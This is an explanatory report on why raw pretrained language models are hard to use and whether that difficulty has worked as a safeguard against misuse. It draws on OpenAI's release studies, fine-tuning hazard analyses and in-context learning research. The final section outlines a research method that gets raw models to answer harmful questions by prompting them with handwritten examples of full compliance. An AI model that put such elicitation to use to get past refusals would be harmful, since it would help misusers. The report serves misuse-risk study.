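# Difficulty of use as an unacknowledged safeguard in raw language models

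## What is a raw model, and why is it hard to use?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one in stages. The first and most expensive stage, pretraining, produces a raw model, which most of the literature calls a base or pretrained model. A raw model predicts text but has not been trained to act as an assistant. Later stages turn it into a chat model, the kind behind ChatGPT, which answers questions and carries out requests. Most people have only used chat models.

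A raw model can hold most of the knowledge of the chat model built from it and still be nearly useless to someone who types in a question. Nobody designed this difficulty as a safeguard, but it may have worked as one, since it also hinders people who want help with something harmful. *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a prevalent assumption that raw models' weakness at following instructions guards against misuse. How far that assumption holds depends on why raw models are hard to use, which comes from how they learn.

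### Predicting the next piece of text

Pretraining needs a very large collection of text. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, list web pages, textbooks, academic papers, code and machine-generated text, with web pages usually taking a large share. Software cuts all of it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, training looks for weights that make this sum as large as possible:

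log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

To generate text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

The training objective does not reward statements for being true or helpful. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with good textbooks, which sometimes print a question, then a wrong answer, then an explanation of the mistake. They found such passages in an openly published pretraining collection, including one on a common error in applying supply and demand. A raw model given a multiple-choice question may therefore produce a wrong option and then explain why it is wrong, which is a good continuation by the standard of its training.

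A raw model may also not answer a question at all. On the web, an answer often follows a question, but so can the next question on an exam, a reply quoting the question, or a digression about why people keep asking it. The model's only evidence about which kind of document it is continuing is the text the user typed, and a single question provides very little.

### One question, two models

In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a version of its model GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. The announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, compared the two models' responses to a harmless request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 returned four more requests of the same type, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution, instead of answering. InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures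 and sent them back to Earth for everyone to see.

Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." A page containing that prompt could easily be a list of exercises, so the model might continue with more exercises.

Inventing more questions is one of several usual failures. Wang and colleagues also list repeating the question, supplying background around it, and answering in a form that people do not want, sometimes with a bare "I don't know" or something very thin. With the moon request, a raw model might print the request a second time, or wander into advice for parents on talking to children about space, or stop after saying that astronauts landed in 1969. (Those three are made-up illustrations; the list of exercises is what GPT-3 really produced.)

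*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives more real examples from raw GPT-3. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, the model wrote three more story assignments, none with a frog. When asked what a list did in a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options without indicating which was right. It responded to a silly question about eating socks after meditation by making up a question-and-answer session on enlightenment. The researchers chose these prompts to make a point, but they did not select among the outputs, and they had not put GPT-3 into a question-answering frame first.

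The paper also reports that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time, so the model had the ability. At that rate, three attempts would produce at least one answer about seven times in eight, and a user would mainly need patience to get one. The difficulty would be greater for someone who could not tell a good answer from a bad one. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin, GPT-3 stated fluently that the pumpkin is a strong magnet and the ball bounces off. Most people can catch that error, but they might miss one in an unfamiliar subject.

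Ouyang and colleagues report that customers seldom sent regular GPT-3 prompts that simply told it what to do. Customers had presumably learned that this did not work. OpenAI needed such prompts to train the first InstructGPT models, so it had to pay contractors to write them.

### From raw model to chat model

OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a small, chosen set of data, and developers usually do it in more than one round.

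Instruction tuning comes first, and it trains the model on example requests, each paired with a good response. As Chan and colleagues explain, the objective is still next-token prediction, with two changes. First, only the tokens of the response count towards the training objective, so the model learns to produce answers rather than requests. Second, special markers, which the developers do not expect anywhere in the pretraining text, show where the user's request ends and the assistant's response begins. Because a good response always follows the assistant marker in these examples, the marker later indicates in real use that the model is continuing a document in which an answer comes next.

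The markers may mean nothing to a raw model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small raw model from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced gibberish when researchers gave it chat-formatted prompts, and they had to go back to plain text.

A second round, preference tuning, uses pairs of responses to the same request, one of which a person (or another model) preferred. Training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. OpenAI did this indirectly for InstructGPT. It trained a separate model to predict which outputs people would like, then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to push GPT-3 towards outputs with high predicted scores. Many accounts treat preference tuning as part of instruction tuning because both serve to make the model do what people ask, and this report does the same from here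 on.

This tuning took far less computing than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues put the two main tuning runs at 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days (one such unit is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations a second), together under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. About 40 contractors did the labelling, and the three datasets held roughly 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the tuned model's output to raw GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred the output of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to that of a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

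OpenAI suggested thinking of the process as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that people struggled to bring out with prompts, because so little extra training could not have taught the model much that was new. OpenAI inferred this from the amount of training, which does not by itself measure what the raw model could do. InstructGPT was easier to use, and it also made up information less often. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, it did so in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

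A small recent experiment tests this more directly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared the raw and tuned versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B at writing lists of twenty samples that should match a target probability distribution. The raw version got one worked example, since raw models do not reliably follow bare instructions. It came within 0.10 of the target on three of five tasks and within 0.20 on all five, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. The tuned version came within 0.10 on all five. The experiment covers only one narrow skill in one fairly small model, but most of the raw version's apparent inability there came from a lack of instructions it could follow.

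Safety training, the remaining stage, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It can use the same training methods, with examples in which the right response is to decline. InstructGPT had not been trained this way, and in most cases it followed the user's instructions even when doing so could cause harm. Ouyang and colleagues called this perhaps the models' greatest limitation. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. More generally, they wrote, "making language models better at following user intentions also makes them easier to misuse."

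### Three reasons for getting no help

Someone who asks a model for help and gets nothing useful may have run into any of three things:

- The model lacks the ability. The knowledge or skill is not in the weights, and no prompt will bring it out.
- The model refuses. It could help, but its output is a decision not to.
- The person cannot steer the model. It has the ability and does not refuse, but getting useful output takes more skill, time or money than the person has or will spend. This cost is usability friction.

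A user may not be able to tell why a raw model gave a thin or wrong answer. The answer might reflect the limits of the model's knowledge, or it might be a plausible continuation of the wrong kind of document. Chan and colleagues argue that researchers who test reasoning in raw models cannot treat an output as an attempt at the right answer, and so cannot infer much about the model's limits from its errors. They are concerned with scientific method, but the same problem applies to safety testing. If a tester asks a raw model a dangerous question and gets a useless answer, this shows that the model is hard to use but may show nothing about its ability. Refusals can be hard to classify too, because raw models sometimes refuse.

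Pretraining supplies most of a model's ability. Instruction tuning makes the model easier to use, for harmful requests as much as for any others, and safety training then teaches it to refuse some of them. In a finished chat model, refusal has therefore replaced difficulty of use as the barrier to misuse. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that the new susceptibility to misuse would have to be solved by models that refuse certain instructions, and that getting them to do this reliably was an open research problem. Difficulty of use affects every request, though less as the user becomes more skilled, whereas refusal depends mainly on what the user asks for and, if designed well, doesn't hinder a student who wants help with homework.

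For a time, InstructGPT was easy to steer, like a chat model, but had no training to refuse, like most raw models. OpenAI could accept that partly because it ran the model on its own computers, where it could review customers' applications, filter content and watch for misuse. Those controls are not available for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and change. After the download, the only barriers left are in the weights, which the new owner can train further. Developers of open-weight models also often publish a raw version next to the chat version. A person with bad intentions can then choose between a chat model that is easy to use but refuses and a raw model that is hard to use but has seldom been trained to refuse.

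### How raw is a raw model?

GPT-3 was almost purely raw, but newer models are raw to varying degrees. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as relatively clean, but warns that nobody can be sure more recent raw models such as Llama and Mistral were not trained on the output of other language models. The web now contains a lot of chatbot text, so a model trained only to continue web pages will still learn how a chatbot answers.

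Some of this is deliberate. The American developer Arcee AI writes in *Trinity Large* that most "base" releases include some instruction data. It published its own 400-billion-weight model in three versions: a lightly tuned chat model, a "Base" trained on the full 17 trillion tokens of pretraining, and a "TrueBase" from the 10-trillion mark with no instruction data. VentureBeat noted that developers typically add such data in the later phases of pretraining, which TrueBase skipped. Even TrueBase was probably trained on some machine-generated text. Arcee AI says that the full dataset includes over 8 trillion machine-generated tokens, and the later phases have room for only 7 trillion.

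Alibaba's Qwen models show that models labeled "base" can differ widely in how they handle chat prompts. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base calls it "pre-trained only" and says it is not for direct interaction, but adds that the chat markers are already trained so that users can adapt the model with less compute using LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that an earlier and much smaller model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, handled the chat format without trouble, while the raw version of Google's Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until they altered the format slightly. Commenters under their post pointed out that Qwen openly included instruction data in the pretraining data for Qwen2, the next generation. Yet Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which is newer than both, is the model that responded to chat-formatted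 prompts with gibberish.

So neither the word "base" on a download page nor the release date is a good guide to how hard a model will be to use. GPT-3, which responded with a list of exercises, is probably among the harder ones. A raw model trained on many thousands of requests with their answers may simply explain the moon landing when asked to.

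## Who has counted difficulty of use as protection, and whom could it stop?

Wang and colleagues called it a prevalent assumption that raw models' difficulty of use is a safeguard, but they named nobody who relied on it. The closest example on record is from OpenAI, whose researchers wrote in 2019 that the people discussing misuse of their latest model showed little technical understanding, and warned that easier tools would help such people. So OpenAI counted difficulty of use as protection, though it expected the protection to weaken. Difficulty of use could mainly stop people with little technical skill, and often only until someone more skilled published an easier version.

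### Three tiers of misusers

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a raw model and the predecessor of GPT-3, but released only the smallest of its four versions. It was worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, so it released the larger ones in steps over the next nine months. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explained why OpenAI finally published the largest version, which had 1.5 billion weights. They sorted potential misusers into three tiers:

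- People with low skill and few resources, who might act out of ideology or plain curiosity.
- People with moderate programming skill and some resources, who are able and willing to build a malicious product such as a tool for web spam.
- "Advanced persistent threats", a security term for highly skilled and well-funded groups, such as those a state sponsors, that pursue a long-term agenda.

OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, which it put down to press coverage, but this had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed limited understanding of machine learning, so Solaiman and colleagues thought these people were unlikely to manage more than trivial attacks. The researchers found no clear sharing of malicious code and only a few explicit public plans. By the final release,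 they thought the threat from the lower tiers was less immediate than OpenAI had first believed.

This influenced a release decision, since OpenAI gave the minimal evidence of planned misuse as one of its reasons for publishing. The researchers acknowledged that the evidence was incomplete because forums show only the people who post on them. State-backed groups don't usually discuss their plans in the open, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

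In 2019, training and running a model took knowledge of machine learning, skill with the software and somewhere to test the results. Even someone who had all of that would have struggled to get a steady supply of convincing messages without a lot of human oversight.

An experiment by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, who worked with OpenAI on the release, gives some idea of the oversight involved. They had three sizes of GPT-2 each write 20 continuations of a real *New York Times* article and kept the three or four most readable from each set. Readers found the selected texts from the 355-million-weight version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to real articles. GPT-2 could therefore produce convincing fake news, but in this set-up a person read 20 drafts and threw away at least 16. (Some of the rejected drafts may have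 been good enough for a less fussy propagandist.)

Solaiman and colleagues did not expect the difficulty to last. They compared it with the cases of the DeepFakes App, which made face-swapping in videos easy, and LOIC, a simple program for flooding a website with traffic. Both had let people do harm that they otherwise lacked the skill to do. The researchers thought that a public service for generating text in bulk could do the same, although they could not predict when. Hobbyists had already built Reddit and Discord bots on top of GPT-2, and websites such as Talk to Transformer made language models simple to use. The researchers expected better tools to narrow the gap between the tiers but not close it.

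### A bot that is right 99% of the time

OpenAI assessed the threat again in 2020, when it presented GPT-3. On the forums, it had found fewer experiments with misuse than before, and no successful ones. It still judged that people with low or moderate skill posed no immediate threat, but said that significant improvements in reliability could change that.

For the top tier, OpenAI consulted professional threat analysts, who had seen no discernible change in the operations that language models might help. They thought the models might not be worth a large investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that they were much better than existing ways of producing text, and because methods for controlling their output were at a very early stage. So poor steerability may have put off even highly skilled groups by making the models bad value for money.

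OpenAI also named ease of use as a significant incentive for attackers. Phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords, is popular with all kinds of attackers because it is cheap, easy and profitable. Language models did not yet fit that pattern because their output varied at random. In OpenAI's example, a disinformation bot that writes coherent posts 99% of the time could save a lot of labour, but a person would still have to filter out the incoherent 1%, which limits how far the operation can grow.

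To illustrate this limit with invented numbers, suppose the operator wants 1,000 posts a day and about ten will be incoherent. Nobody knows in advance which ten, so a person has to read all 1,000. At ten seconds each, this takes nearly three hours. Writing the posts by hand at two minutes each would take 33 hours, so the bot has removed more than 90% of the work. But the reading time still grows in proportion to the number of posts, and a campaign of 100,000 posts a day would need about 35 people reading full time.

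The operator could also skip the check. A spammer loses almost nothing if 1% of the emails are garbled. Someone running a fake account that has to pass for a real person has more to lose. If each post independently has a 1% chance of being incoherent, an account that posts 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one slip. If the chance per post is 0.1%, that figure falls below 10%. For misuses where this barrier mattered, a gain in reliability of less than one percentage point could remove much of it.

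OpenAI suspected that researchers would eventually build models consistent and steerable enough to be more attractive to malicious actors. Less than two years later, it announced InstructGPT, a big step toward such models. Its builders acknowledged the greater risk that people would misuse it to produce convincing misinformation and hateful or abusive content.

Later work on open models describes the same trade-off. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reports that many open instruction-tuned models complied with unsafe requests, often with convincing answers, and that this made malicious use easier. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, links training in compliance to a greater risk of unsafe responses. If making a model easier to use also makes it easier to misuse, the earlier difficulty must have offered some protection, but neither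 paper estimates how much.

### Propaganda was already easy

The difficulty also varied a great deal with the task. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, compared how much work it took to get extremist propaganda out of GPT-2 and GPT-3. They worked at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC), which had studied GPT-2 as one of OpenAI's partners.

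With GPT-2, CTEC had to collect a large set of extremist texts and fine-tune the model on them for 10 to 12 hours. It used a modest rented computer, to match what a group without state backing could afford. A model tuned on one ideology could not easily write for another, and everything it wrote kept the tone of a manifesto. GPT-3 needed only a few short prompts, and the samples that McGuffie and Newhouse published came from their first or second attempt. They concluded that steering GPT-3 took no technical knowledge, provided the user had access to a copy hosted by someone else. Hosting one's own copy still took the resources of a large organisation. At the time, OpenAI controlled access to GPT-3 and had safeguards that CTEC considered strong, so CTEC worried mainly about an unregulated imitation.

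GPT-3 was a raw model too, but it was easy to use for producing forum posts, partly because raw models are suited to imitation. Given a few posts, it would naturally continue with more, which is what the user wants. The same tendency made GPT-3 useless for explaining the moon landing, because it treated the request as part of a list of exercises and continued the list. A raw model may therefore be much harder to use for correct step-by-step help than for imitating existing text.

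The study is limited evidence about novices because its researchers knew extremist writing well and could tell good imitations from bad ones. They did not test whether an untrained person would get the same results, or whether anyone would find the propaganda persuasive.

### Is "unacknowledged" fair?

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of raw models with up to 65 billion weights, to approved researchers only. Within days someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and anyone could get the weights. Commentators disagreed about what an ordinary person could do with them. ZME Science, a popular science site, thought the download did little for the average user because the system took a lot of experience to set up. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* said that fine-tuning LLaMA for harmful purposes would take a fair amount of technical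 skill, but that using it for spam or disinformation was "eminently possible". But the article later treats getting LLaMA to help with malware or explosives as merely a question of fine-tuning.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley gave difficulty of use no weight. In a U.S. Senate letter (2023) to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, they complained that LLaMA had "seemingly minimal protections" because it did not refuse requests. They wrote that ChatGPT declined to write a note in which a supposed son asks for money to get out of trouble, whereas LLaMA would write it. They also pointed out that people were already using LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and said Meta appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment before releasing the model.

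By 2025 the idea had entered the literature on model release. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argued that people need more than a developer making a model available. They also need the computing resources to run it and the technical means to use it, and the model has to be useful for their purpose. The paper gave "technical usability" its own category. The researchers wrote that user interfaces can open models to malicious actors with low computer literacy, and that the cost of large or high-quality outputs can deter such actors.

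"Unacknowledged" is therefore too strong if it means nobody had noticed. OpenAI wrote about the role of skill in 2019 and about steerability in 2020, and Solaiman and colleagues later built a framework around access. "Unmeasured" would be fairer, because none of these researchers estimated how many people the difficulty had stopped or said when developers should no longer rely on it.

It is harder to show that anyone held the specific belief that Wang and colleagues challenged. OpenAI was counting on several obstacles, and the difficulty of getting a raw model to follow instructions was only one of them. Many developers who published raw models without safety training may have assumed that the models were too awkward to abuse. They might equally have thought the models too weak to be dangerous, or not have thought much about misuse. We can't tell which from their decision to publish.

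### Barriers in series

To do harm with a model, a person has to get past all three of the obstacles described earlier: difficulty of steering, refusal and lack of ability. They also need a motive and, for many harms, things that no model supplies, such as equipment, money, a list of victims or practical skill. The number of people who succeed can be written as a product:

successes = N × s × r × a × m

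N is the number of people with a motive, and s is the share of them who can steer the model. Of those who can, r is the share whom refusals do not stop. Of those left, a is the share who want something the model can do, and m is the share of these who have the materials and practical skill. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, and raising another factor changes nothing.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 would-be misusers, 20 can turn a raw model into a usable assistant, and 600, including those 20, can run one that somebody else has published. The usable model does not refuse requests. For spam, suppose half of each group has the other things needed, such as email addresses. For an attack that requires a laboratory, suppose 10% of the 20 skilled people have the equipment and practical skill, but only 1% of the other 580 do. The last case is a task that the model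 cannot help with.

| Misuse (invented numbers) | Succeed if each must tune a model | Succeed if a usable model is available | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10 | 300 | 30 times |
| Attack needing a laboratory | 2 | about 8 | 4 times |
| Task beyond the model's ability | 0 | 0 | none |

The published model raises the number of people who can steer it by a factor of thirty in every row, but only spam increases by as much. The laboratory attack increases less because the newcomers are less likely to have the other things they need. That seems a reasonable guess about people with less technical skill, but it is only a guess. A fourfold rise in something rare and very harmful could still matter more than a thirtyfold rise in spam.

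Removing the difficulty also matters less if people already have another way to reach the same goal. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning how much risk a release adds compared with existing alternatives such as closed models or other technologies. For disinformation, one alternative is to pay people to write it. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises an October 2020 meeting on GPT-3. One participant thought human labour might still be more cost-effective, while others thought automated text would be much cheaper than training and paying writers. They agreed that someone should study the economics. The meeting's open questions include how much money and skill misuse would take compared with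 other methods.

Barriers in series also make OpenAI's early monitoring hard to interpret. OpenAI saw very little misuse of GPT-2, and the people interested in misusing it lacked skill, but this does not show that lack of skill stopped them. GPT-2 was also weak by later standards, and perhaps nobody with the skill thought it was worth misusing. The same applies to a weak open-weight model today. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that where a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of releasing its weights may outweigh the added risk. Difficulty of use makes no difference to dangerous tasks that the model cannot do. As models improve, it may become the only remaining barrier, and nobody will have tested how well it works.

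### A cost that one person can pay for everyone

Some of the cost of getting useful output from a raw model falls on every user, and some of it needs to fall on only one person, who can then publish the result. Tuning a raw model into an assistant is a cost that one person can pay for everyone. If it takes 40 hours and running the finished download takes one, then 600 people working separately would spend more than 24,000 hours. If one of them publishes the result, all 600 together need about 640. (These numbers are invented too.)

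This changes the question about skill. For a cost that falls on every user, what matters is how many people can pay it. For a cost that only one person needs to pay, what matters is whether anyone who can pay it will also publish. Suppose that each of the 20 skilled people in the earlier example has a 5% chance of publishing a usable model. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

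With 100 skilled people, the chance is over 99%. The real chance may well be higher, because people don't need bad intentions to publish a version of a raw model that is easier to use. Most who make one probably want a better writing assistant or a chatbot for their own language.

The middle tier therefore matters out of proportion to its size. A well-funded group in the top tier can hire people to overcome the difficulty, and will do so if the model seems worth it. Low-skilled people mostly cannot overcome it, but they can use what the middle tier makes, and OpenAI described that tier's members as willing to build a malicious product. So a barrier that stops 980 people out of 1,000 may stop almost nobody a month after someone uploads the first such product.

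Some of the work is harder to share. The bot operator has to check each new batch of posts. A person who wants advice on an unfamiliar subject has to judge whether the answer is right, and a well-tuned model's mistakes can be more convincing. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* warns that the confident style of instruction-tuned models can hide failures of reasoning. A user who cannot spot these failures may get further with such a model than with a raw one, or may just be misled more easily.

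Hardware falls somewhere in between. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that running the chat version of Llama 3.1 405B, one of Meta's largest open-weight models, took at least eight H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. But people could also pay a company to host it, at about $5 per million tokens of input and $16 per million of output, because a host spreads the fixed cost over its customers. The host can, however, monitor use and cut off a misuser's access. Small models can avoid the need for a host. A distilled version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller model trained to imitate the original) could already run on a personal computer.

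### Would more people try?

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed number of people with a motive, but lower costs might also tempt people who would not otherwise bother. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) argued that cheaper fine-tuning would, overall, lead more people to misuse models. Their main example was chemical attacks by small groups without state backing, although they noted that the models of the time did not seem helpful for this.

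They assumed that members of these groups already want to carry out an attack, and that what an attacker gains does not depend on how easy fine-tuning is. A potential attacker acts if the net benefit, meaning the gain minus the cost, is above zero. Coaching from a fine-tuned model lowers the cost and so raises everyone's net benefit. If the cost falls by d, the people who change their minds are those whose net benefit was between −d and zero.

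The argument implies that easier fine-tuning would lead to more misuse, but not how much more. Because little else stands in the way of spam, there may be a great many people for whom it is just short of worthwhile. For a chemical attack there may be hardly any, because fine-tuning is a small part of the total effort and expense. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues offered no data on this, and it would be very hard to collect.

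They did consider cases where the main obstacle is expertise rather than the cost of computing. They thought that writing fine-tuning code should not delay people for long, because many tutorials and free software packages exist, but that finding the right training data could be much harder, depending on the subject. They expected removing safeguards to be extremely cheap and to require no rare data, but were much less sure that a small group could add dangerous abilities that a model lacked. Some of the relevant knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing and seldom write it down.

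Cheaper fine-tuning also helps defenders, so it might in principle deter attackers through better policing. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues thought this would not make up for the help to attackers. They were thinking of states as the defenders, which deter attacks by identifying and punishing those responsible. States can already afford to build whatever models they need, so a lower price changes little for them. They more often fail to trace an attack because they lack sensors in the right places than because they cannot process the data, and they may be unable to punish a known attacker who is in another country.

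Falling training costs could also make published weights less important, since people might eventually train a dangerous model from scratch. The researchers replied that this would take a long time. If a model costs $100 million to train and the price halves every nine months, the price will take about 12 years to fall to $1,000. Societies could use those years to prepare, for example by developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

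They were less sure how much harm the extra attacks would do. Cheaper fine-tuning might improve automated searches for software vulnerabilities, and if defenders found and fixed the flaws first, total damage could fall even as the number of attacks rose.

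## How much can prompting alone get out of a raw model?

Someone with a good prompt can get quite a lot out of a raw model. In late 2023, researchers got raw models to answer everyday questions about as well as their chat versions by putting fewer than 700 words in front of each question. A few months later, Wang and colleagues did something similar with harmful questions, and GPT-4 scored the answers above those of chat models fine-tuned to misbehave. Both results look weaker on closer inspection, and some raw models refuse to answer.

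### Steering by example

Few-shot prompting means placing worked examples in the prompt so that the model continues the pattern. This doesn't change the weights, so the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. In a simple example from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then begins a third line with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish". Without the first two lines, "a physicist" would be just as good a continuation.

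Their explanation starts from the fact that most documents stick to one subject and format. A model that predicts text well therefore has to work out what kind of document it is continuing, which Xie and colleagues call the latent concept. Slightly simplified, the prediction is

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all concepts. In other words, the model averages over the kinds of document that the prompt might belong to, weighted by how probable each kind is, and every worked example changes the weights.

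The moon-landing request, with invented numbers, shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a lone request has a 90% chance of coming from a list of exercises and a 10% chance of coming from a page of questions with answers, and that a request followed by a good answer is 20 times as likely on the second kind of page. The chance that the model is continuing a page with answers then rises from 10% to 69% after one worked example, 98% after two, and 99.9% after three. In general, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is exp(n × r), where n is the number of examples and r, a negative number, measures how much worse the wrong concept fits an average example. In this example, r is about −3.

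Few-shot prompts change subject more abruptly than ordinary text, though. A biography seldom jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Using a simplified mathematical model of text, Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still works if each example adds more information about the concept than the abrupt transitions remove. Their experiments used a small artificial dataset. They also found that larger models learned better from examples even when they were no better at predicting the training text, which the theory does not explain. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) identifies two further challenges, which are explaining how a model acquires its concepts in pretraining and how examples lead it to the right one. Researchers still build on the account, as in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*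 (2025).

If this account is roughly right, examples in the prompt mostly select an ability the model already has, whether that ability is harmless or harmful.

### An assistant in 671 words

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) began *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by measuring how much tuning had changed Llama-2-7B. They had the chat version answer 1,000 requests and checked what the raw version would have chosen at each token. The chat version's token was the raw version's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the differences were stylistic, such as greetings, list openings, warnings and apologies, and they were largest near the start of an answer.

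This comparison favors the raw model, because at every point it was given the chat model's answer so far to continue. In an answer of 250 tokens, the remaining 7.8% is about 20 places where the raw model would probably have chosen a different token. If one of those places is at the very beginning, the raw model can end up writing a list of exercises instead of an answer.

Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt, called URIAL, to supply the missing start. In 671 words, it describes a helpful, honest and polite assistant and gives three questions with answers in the style of ChatGPT. They tested it on 1,000 requests, 200 of them to test safety. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. Raw Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 when given only the question and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the chat version's 4.47. Raw Llama-2-70B rose from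 3.33 to 4.74, slightly above its chat version's 4.67. With one example instead of three, the raw 70B model averaged 4.62.

Much of the difficulty of using a raw model for everyday questions was in writing one good prompt. The same 671-word prompt goes before every question, and a user can paste it in without knowing why it works. However, Lin and colleagues warned that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

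URIAL did less well in later tests. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried it on more models with MT-Bench, a standard set of questions with follow-ups that GPT-4 scores out of 10. With URIAL, raw Llama-3-70B scored 7.71 on first questions and 5.09 on follow-ups, while the tuned version scored 8.96 and 8.51. The raw version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let them use, did about as well as raw Llama-3-70B on both. URIAL beat tuning on first questions for only two models, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their original tests.

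Part of the trouble with follow-up questions came from the prompt. URIAL's examples each contain one question and one answer. When Zhao and colleagues added a second exchange to each, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version. On first questions, adding more examples stopped helping somewhere between 10 and 30. Choosing examples carefully helped more, and three picked by a search through 100 candidates raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-question score from 6.95 to 7.81.

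Zhao and colleagues also found that examples were not always necessary. Raw Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 without examples when the software always picked the most probable token, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Tuned models did well whatever the sampling settings, but raw models were sensitive to them. Some of a raw model's apparent failures to understand a request therefore result from an unlucky choice of tokens.

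Another of their tests fits Xie and colleagues' account. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 with no examples and 6.83 when the prompt contained only the answers from the examples. The score fell to 4.48 when the prompt contained only the questions, which on their own look like a list of exercises.

### The same method with harmful questions

Wang and colleagues collected 240 harmful questions, 30 in each of eight categories that OpenAI prohibited: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, fraud, physical harm, pornography, privacy and economic harm. They tested five raw models, the three sizes of Llama 2 and two Chinese models, Baichuan2-7B and InternLM-7B. Each model received the questions alone, then with the harmless URIAL prompt, then with a few plain worked examples, and finally with handwritten examples of a model fully answering harmful requests. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the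 chat versions of the same models to misbehave and gave them the questions alone.

GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on relevance (how closely it followed the user's request), clarity, factuality, depth (how well it supported its points) and technical detail. The table gives the average of the five scores.

| Model | Bare question | URIAL | Plain examples | Handwritten examples | Chat model fine-tuned to misbehave |
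|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.05 | 3.61 | 3.75 | 4.30 | 3.93 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2.83 | 3.29 | 3.54 | 4.15 | 3.75 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.13 | 3.29 | 3.71 | 4.20 | 3.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 2.24 | 3.29 | 3.28 | 3.80 | 3.54 |
| InternLM-7B | 2.59 | 3.59 | 3.42 | 3.99 | 2.96 |

The handwritten examples ranked first for every model. They also worked in Chinese, German and French, though less well than in English. Wang and colleagues concluded that exploiting the weakness requires no specialised knowledge or training and that almost anyone could do it.

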